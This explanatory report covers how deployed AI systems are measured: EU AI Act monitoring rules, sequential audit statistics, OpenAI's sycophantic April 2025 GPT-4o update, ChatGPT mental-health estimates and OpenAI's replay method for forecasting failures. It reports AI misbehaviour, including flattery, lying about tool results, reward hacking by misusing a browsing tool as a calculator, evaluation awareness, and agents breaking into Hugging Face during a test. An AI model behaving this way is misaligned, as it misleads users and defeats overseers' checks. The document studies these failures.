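The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are used for certain sensitive purposes, such as assessing credit or choosing job applicants, or if they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The three articles that deal most directly with performance in use apply mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

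In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Article | What the provider must do | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
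| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed only the sections of Chapter III that contain the tests for high-risk status and the main duties that come with it. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, confirms that the delay is limited to that chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they have formally applied since August 2026.

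The EU AI Act's monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems probably bind almost nobody yet. The rules that classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk, for example, have not taken effect. For high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, an amended transitional rule applies the Act to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A credit-scoring system on sale today therefore seems to be exempt from the monitoring and reporting duties. This exemption is an interpretation of the text, and a court could reach a different one.

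The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model if the design stays the same, so a provider that launches in November 2027 could keep selling the system for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change. This matters for products like Epic's second sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data.

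The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. Other parts of the Act apply, including bans on certain practices and most transparency duties. The Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose requirements move to December 2027.

The supporting documents are also late. The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, neither due until 2 September 2027. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally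 presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without a standard on accuracy, providers have to judge for themselves what level is "appropriate".

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report incidents in which a high-risk system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights. Deadlines range from two to 15 days (Jones Walker, 2025). Providers normally have 15 days after they learn of an incident, but 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The European Commission has published a draft reporting template and guidance for comment (*AI Act*, 2025).

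These reporting deadlines are the Act's clearest numbers, but they don't limit how many failures a provider may have. The deadlines start when the provider learns of an incident, so a company that monitors poorly will discover and report fewer incidents, just as school districts without cameras on their buses could not count Waymo's illegal passes. Comparing providers by their number of reports would also require a denominator, such as how often people used each system.

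The Act has separate reporting rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, but that the reporting requirement may not cover future incidents.

### Who should choose the numbers

One argument for leaving limits open is that a single number would suit few systems. The health systems that tested Epic's second model, for example, needed very different score thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. EU lawmakers similarly said they abandoned the binding template to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. Fixed limits can also become outdated, and they encourage companies to improve the measured figure and neglect what isn't measured.

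But a provider that chooses its own metric can choose a flattering one. A seller of facial recognition could declare its false alerts per face instead of per alert, and a buyer would learn very little by comparing two products that used different denominators. A provider that sets its own limit can abuse that freedom just as easily. It could adopt a target as lenient as that of the Holyhead port trial, or set the limit after seeing the results, so that it always passes. The word "predetermined" in SR 11-7 guarded against setting the limit afterward, and "established" in SR 26-2 does so less clearly.

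Some regulators do use a common threshold. Under the US four-fifths rule for hiring, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a warning sign of discrimination. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is low enough to call for an explanation. The rule can cover very different employers because it compares groups within each one, so it works whether a job is easy or hard to get. An absolute limit on error rates doesn't adjust for difficulty in this way. Even the four-fifths rule is unreliable for an employer with only a handful of applicants, because one extra hire can change the result.

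By contrast, legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this. Mandatory error limits would presumably add to that burden. A lighter requirement would be for each provider to publish its metric, denominator, limit and planned response before launch. The provider could still choose a lax limit, but customers and regulators would see it, and the provider couldn't quietly relax it after a bad month.

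### The false alarms in 52 weekly checks

A limit fixed in advance can still produce misleading alarms if an organisation checks it repeatedly. Suppose a company tests every week whether its system's error rate has risen, using the conventional 5% significance level. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

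The company should expect two to three false alarms a year. Its staff may learn to ignore them, as nurses do when a sepsis alert goes off too often.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 52, which requires much stronger evidence each week but slows detection. Suppose reviewers check 400 outputs a week and the normal error rate is 5%, or 20 errors. An ordinary weekly test would raise an alarm at 28 errors, while the corrected test would raise one only at 36. If the true error rate rose to 7%, the ordinary test would detect it in about half of all weeks, but the corrected test in only about one week in 13. The company would have fewer false alarms, but would take an average of three months to detect the increase.

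Much of this delay is avoidable. The corrected test is applied to each week separately, so three weeks in a row with 30 errors each don't trigger it, although together they are strong evidence of a problem.

### Audits as continuous tests of a risk limit

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose that auditors treat their work as this kind of statistical problem. An auditor would first turn a requirement, such as safety or fairness, into a measurable limit on risk, then keep estimating the chance that the system in use violates that limit and trigger a response when the chance became too high. They suggest building on sequential methods, which remain valid however often the auditor looks at the data.

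A simple version works like a bet against the claim that the error rate is within a 5% limit. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every reviewed output, using 7% as the error rate worth detecting:

After an error: score × 0.07/0.05 = score × 1.4

After a correct output: score × 0.93/0.95 ≈ score × 0.979

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair and the score has no upward trend. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check it after every output for years with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm in total. If the error rate is 7% from the start, the score typically grows more than fourfold each week and passes 20 after two or three weeks, whereas the corrected weekly test takes 13 weeks on average.

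The method can be slow to detect a problem. If the true error rate is 6%, above the limit but below the rate the auditor chose to look for, detection could take most of a year. A long good record also delays detection, because the score shrinks by about three-quarters every week that the system performs normally. If errors rose to 7% after ten good weeks, the alarm would take about 11 more weeks. The auditor can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But false alarms then become inevitable in the long run, and the organisation has to decide how often it can tolerate one.

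No statistical method can choose the requirement itself. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the share of high-risk labels that were wrong was about the same for each group.

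A hypothetical example shows how both can be right. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 reoffend, and the software flags 500 people, 350 of them correctly. In another group of 1,000, 250 reoffend, and it flags 200, 140 of them correctly. Precision is 70% in both groups, but the software wrongly flags 30% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group (150 of 500) and 8% in the second (60 of 750). The system would pass every weekly audit that limits differences in precision and fail every one that limits differences in false positive rates, however carefully the auditors handled the uncertainty.

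*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* is a position paper with no new experiment, so it doesn't show that continuous audits would work better in practice. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may lack ground truth and that people rarely agree on a precise definition of safety. They also ask who would audit the auditor when it is another AI model. If that model wrongly marks 3% of correct outputs as errors, a system with a true error rate of 4% will appear to have one of about 7%. The sequential test above would then usually raise an alarm within a few weeks, even though the system had stayed within its limit.

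## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: when user ratings pointed the wrong way

OpenAI also chooses its own measures when it decides whether to update ChatGPT. In April 2025 these included the reactions of real users, who favoured a version that the company had to withdraw within days. That version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

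### How the update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

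The company then put the model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Responses to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testing | Impressions of staff who talked with the model at length | Some felt it was "slightly" off |
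| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

In an A/B test, a company gives a random group of live users a new version, keeps another group on the current one, and compares the two. In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions this way. Users preferred the responses of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

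Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers overrode a specific warning, not just a vague unease. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

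OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in science and coding. A/B tests can miss this kind of problem because they compare a candidate only with the version in use. If each update in a series makes the model slightly more flattering and slightly more popular, every one will pass.

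### How flattery raises an approval rate

The A/B test had avoided the usual faults of laboratory tests, since its users and their messages were real. Its fault was in the outcome it measured. Suppose users approve of 60% of honest responses and 80% of flattering ones. If *q* is the share of responses that are flattering,

Approval rate = 60% × (1 − *q*) + 80% × *q*

When *q* is 5%, the approval rate is 61%. If an update raises *q* to 30%, approval rises to 66%, although no response has become more useful. A larger test would only measure this misleading increase more precisely.

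OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests tracked it, so the company had no count of sycophantic responses to compare with the approval rate. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Later research supports the assumption that users often prefer flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and measured how often each version answered factual questions correctly when a user kept pushing a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned about 400 people to discuss policy questions or revise emails with one of the four versions.

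| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other three |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Told to put agreement first | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

The fourth, mildly sycophantic version also got higher ratings than the accurate one. Users' ratings therefore did not distinguish a model that was right 60% of the time under pressure from one that was right 9% of the time. The comparison is indirect, because participants did not discuss the factual questions used to measure accuracy. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences in ratings.

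*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in user ratings of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that could distort their beliefs or lead them to act against their own values than to conversations in general. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it and told the chatbot that the words were not really theirs. A rating given when the draft appeared would not have reflected that regret.

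Other effects may take weeks to develop. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use none. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated it as more understanding and more helpful after each session, but over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, and participants spent no less time with other people.

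In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots. The sycophantic one would have won an A/B test based on preference, since 54.6% chose to continue with it.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and announced a list of changes.

| Promise in spring 2025 | What is known of its adoption |
|---|---|
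| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published sycophancy results for its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025 |
| Treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch | Standard safety tests now cover mental health and emotional reliance, but it is unclear whether a poor result has stopped a release |
| Give long-term satisfaction much more weight | Unclear, and daily use was still a company target in October 2025 |
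| Offer a choice of personalities | Available by November 2025 |
| Explain the limitations of even small updates | A report on an August 2026 update disclosed a worse result on a self-harm test |
| Add an opt-in trial phase and give expert testers more weight | Unclear from outside the company |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* confirms the new mental health tests, which cover delusions, psychosis and mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

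That is a reasonable use of the measure, but people also return to something they depend on. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the result does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes. Still, more daily use can't serve as evidence that users are doing well.

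When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming responses had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

### Counting sycophantic responses

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5, compares the new model's sycophancy with that of the latest GPT-4o in two ways. One was an offline evaluation, in which OpenAI gave both models the same fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower.

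For the online measurement, OpenAI randomly sampled responses to real users during early A/B tests and estimated the share that were sycophantic. That share was 69% lower with GPT-5 among free users and 75% lower among paid users. A/B tests had misled OpenAI in April, when it used them to measure users' approval instead of sycophancy.

The offline score depends on how many difficult messages the designers included, while the live sample reflects the actual mix. Both showed similar reductions, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

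OpenAI published only the relative fall in sycophancy, so the remaining rate is unknown. A 69% reduction could mean a drop from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the same grader, or a similar one, later scored the live responses, part of the measured improvement may come from GPT-5 learning forms of sycophancy that the grader doesn't detect. People not involved in the training could check for this by labelling a sample of responses themselves.

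### Signs of crisis among 800 million users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three more serious problems in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent) |
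| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even the smallest share of users represents a great many people:

0.07% × 800 million = 560,000 people a week

The same calculation gives 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

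The share of users indicates how many people may need help, while the share of messages indicates how much of ChatGPT's traffic requires a careful response. Dividing the share of messages by the share of users gives a rough idea of how concentrated the problem is. For psychosis and mania, 0.01% / 0.07% is about one-seventh, so the average affected user sends about one-seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. If the average user sent 20 messages a week, the average affected user would send about three flagged messages a week. This calculation does not work for suicide because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for users.

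Both rates can fall without anyone becoming safer. The share of messages falls if healthy users start sending more messages about homework, and the share of users falls if millions of new people join and use ChatGPT lightly. A weekly share also does not measure how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would stay at 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 3.6%.

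The estimates also do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the people counted would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have found the chatbot helpful. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Estimating ChatGPT's effect would require comparing its users with similar people who did not use it.

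### How reliable the estimates are

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used the definitions to identify conversations. It warned that the signs are so rare that small differences in method can change the results substantially. Suppose one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis, and a grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it would flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The share of messages flagged would be 0.11%, about 11 times the true rate.

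Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how often the grader makes them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but its October announcement did not include the grader's precision or sensitivity. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 560,000 is too high or too low.

OpenAI also estimated how much an October update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards. It used real traffic, an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, and ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists. The reductions shown below for the automated test are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

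| Problem | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated test, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI's headline figure of 65% to 80% comes from real traffic. The clinicians saw a smaller improvement in every category. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the clinicians rated difficult conversations and compared the update with a different model. But the gap is still a reason not to use the headline figure to estimate how much better clinicians would judge ChatGPT to be.

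The clinicians did not always agree with each other either. Their judgements of whether a response was desirable matched in 71% to 77% of cases. If about half the responses were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

(71% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 0.42

(77% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 0.54

On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Clinicians therefore agreed far more often than chance, but an automated grader trained to match one of them would still often contradict another.

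### Criticism of OpenAI's definitions and data

OpenAI defines a good response, trains the model to produce it and reports how often the model succeeds, but critics may reject the definition. For example, OpenAI published a model response to a user who said they liked talking to AI more than to real people. The response encourages human contact but ends by asking what makes conversations with ChatGPT feel easier or better. Platformer's reporter objected that the question invites a compliment and prolongs the conversation.

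Willison (2025), a software developer, complained that OpenAI revealed almost nothing beyond broad category names about the contents of its "Production Benchmarks", the test sets behind many of its safety scores. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, as saying that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

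Independent researchers have little data for checking how often chatbot conversations go wrong. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes two studies of nearly 400,000 messages from just 19 people, and a Canadian project that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes. These can show how a conversation goes wrong but not how often, because people submit their stories after something has gone wrong and there is no total to compare them with.

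OpenAI had conceded some of this in advance, describing the October figures as initial estimates that might change materially and warning that later measurements might not be comparable. These caveats are honest, but they make it hard for outsiders to hold the company to its claimed improvement.

### The figures from 2026

Platformer had hoped for updated data within six months to a year. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations, but it gave no new estimates of how many users were in crisis. The October 2025 estimates still appear to be the latest.

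OpenAI has instead reported progress on difficult test cases. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described changes that help the model notice gradually emerging danger. Safe responses rose by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, also reports gains on such conversations. OpenAI states that error rates on its hard cases do not represent average traffic, so neither result can be used to update the October estimates.

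Offline and live tests of an August 2026 update gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke the company's safety policies rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with the new one. But live experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model while it investigated the discrepancy.

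In May 2025 OpenAI had promised to block launches on the basis of indirect evidence even when A/B tests looked good. The August decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because the live experiment counted bad responses instead of satisfied users. But the experiment may still have been too small to detect the problem. Suppose each model handles a million messages, 500 of which (0.05%) concern suicide, and the old model responds badly to 10 of those. Even if the new model responded badly to 20, the difference would not be statistically significant.

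The report on the update does not state how many messages the experiment covered. A live experiment also exposes some users to a failure before anyone can count it, which is one reason OpenAI has tried to forecast failure rates before release.

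## Replaying real ChatGPT conversations to forecast a new model's failures

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting a new model's failures. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes one of the old model's answers, and has an unreleased model write a replacement. Graders then count the bad answers. As in a silent trial of a sepsis alert, the cases are real but nobody receives the output.

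*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what ChatGPT did after release. All 11 authors work at OpenAI.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

1. Evaluators sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model, so every eligible message is equally likely to come up.
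2. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
3. The candidate model writes the next response, in an environment as close to the real ChatGPT as the evaluators can make it.
4. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
5. The evaluators add any new kinds to their list, freeze the graders' instructions, and count. The share of responses that show a failure is the forecast for that failure.
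6. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders score its real conversations, and the evaluators compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user sent five messages about a tax problem and the third is sampled for replay. The new model sees the first three messages and the old model's first two answers, then writes the third answer. It writes only one response per conversation, so the replay can't show how the user would have reacted or where the new model would have led a long conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

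Because the conversations are sampled uniformly, nobody has to guess in advance which situations will cause trouble. But the graders count only the failures their instructions describe. Sycophancy was not among the 20 kinds of failure that OpenAI tracked, so in a replay, only the audit could have detected the flattery in the April 2025 update.

### 1.3 million conversations

| Model in use | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
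|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

All four are Thinking models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. The researchers used each model's conversations to forecast the next model's failures, which gave them three sets of 20 forecasts. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

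Eleven of the 20 categories are content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. Eight are misaligned behaviours, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. The last is evaluation awareness. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded only the final response in each conversation.

The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and other companies' software that calls the models directly. People may well choose Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions, so the measured rates for self-harm, for example, could differ from those across all of ChatGPT.

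### Why hard prompts don't give real rates

For earlier models, OpenAI's system cards relied heavily on its Production Benchmarks. These also consist of real conversations, but OpenAI built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. The next table compares GPT-5.4's scores on these hard prompts, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), with its later rates in real conversations.

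| Category | Bad responses to hard prompts | Bad responses in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.0037% | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |

No single factor converts the first column into the second. Sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence in real use, even though graphic violence looks like the bigger problem on hard prompts.

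Hard prompts are still useful for checking whether a model has improved where its predecessors were weak, and for rehearsing dangerous situations that are rare in an ordinary sample. A thousand random conversations would probably include no bad response about self-harm. But an error that affects a few hard prompts can change the score a lot. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of bad responses to hard prompts about hate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

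### Forecasting whether a failure will rise or fall

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues focused on changes of at least 1.5-fold, because smaller ones matter less and are harder to tell from noise. They could compare the two methods on 13 of these changes. Replay predicted the right direction for 12 (92%), while hard prompts did so for seven (54%). Across all tracked categories, including those without hard prompts, replay was right for 84% of changes this large.

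The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on extremism, where every model had a 0% failure rate on the hard prompts. The hard prompts therefore predicted no change in all three extremism cases and were wrong each time. This is a weakness, since a test that no model fails can't detect a change. But without extremism, the replay was right in nine of 10 cases and the hard prompts in seven. If small changes count as well, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. Nine of the 13 large changes come from the two retrospective releases.

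OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times. The error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so forecasting either 5 or 20 when the real rate is 10 is an error of 2 times. The correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are always about a hundred times as common as others. A forecast that each kind of failure would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2 would also have scored well. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for that forecast, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

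### Two tests against simpler forecasts

The researchers preregistered this comparison, publicly recording their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests before looking at the results. One hypothesis was that the replay would forecast GPT-5.4's failures better than GPT-5.2's real rates did. Another was that it would do better than an estimate from hard prompts.

To score a forecast, they calculated how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a rare failure with real rate *r*, forecast *p* and previous rate *b*, the replay's penalty minus that of the previous rate is roughly

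*r* × ln(*b*/*p*) + *p* − *b*

A positive result means that the replay did worse. The table gives the rates and the differences in penalty per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1 |
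| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +100 |
| All 20 categories | | | | +65 |

The replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but two large misses made its total penalty higher. The test gave *p* = 0.66, meaning that if chance had decided which forecast did better in each category, the replay would have done at least this well 66% of the time. The data therefore provide no evidence that the replay forecasts better than assuming nothing will change.

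The test comparing the replay with hard prompts gave *p* = 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With nine comparable categories, chance could have produced 2^9 = 512 patterns of wins and losses, and 24 of them would have favoured the replay at least as strongly. Hard prompts were a fairly weak baseline, though, because the researchers converted scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to just three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's score of 0% led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4.

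The history of the tests weakens this result further. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, around the time of GPT-5.4's release, then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then the model had been in use for more than a month, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. Afterwards, the researchers found two errors in their comparison figures, both of which had favoured the replay. One was a typing error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, and the other affected the estimates from hard prompts.

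| Version of the analysis | *p* against the previous rate | *p* against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, with errors corrected after the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The original forecasts failed both tests. Williams and colleagues write that, because of the late corrections, nobody should treat the 0.047 as confirmation of their hypothesis. To their credit, they published all three versions, including the corrections that made their method look worse.

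They argue that the replay is most useful when rates change. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the other nine. Grouping categories this way favours the replay, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least 1.5 times in the first group. Developers also don't know before release which categories will change that much.

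Large increases matter most for safety. Five failures, shown in the first five rows of the table above, more than doubled in rate between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replay predicted increases for three of them, but only its forecast for lying about tools, which tripled, was almost exactly right. It predicted decreases for the other two, emotional reliance and calculator hacking, so a developer would have expected an improvement.

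### The calculator hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers intended. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought OpenAI had nearly solved the problem, when it had become three times as common.

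The error could have come from the inputs, if people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2. Or it could have come from the test environment, if the replay ran the model or its tools differently from the real ChatGPT. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer a sample of its own conversations again. They could then split the error into two factors:

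forecast / real rate = (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

The first factor isolates the change in inputs, because only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment and only the environment differs. The largest error from inputs in any of the 20 categories was about 2.5 times. The total error in calculator hacking was 21 times, so the environment must account for an error of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8 times.

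Williams and colleagues consider this encouraging, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results a month later.

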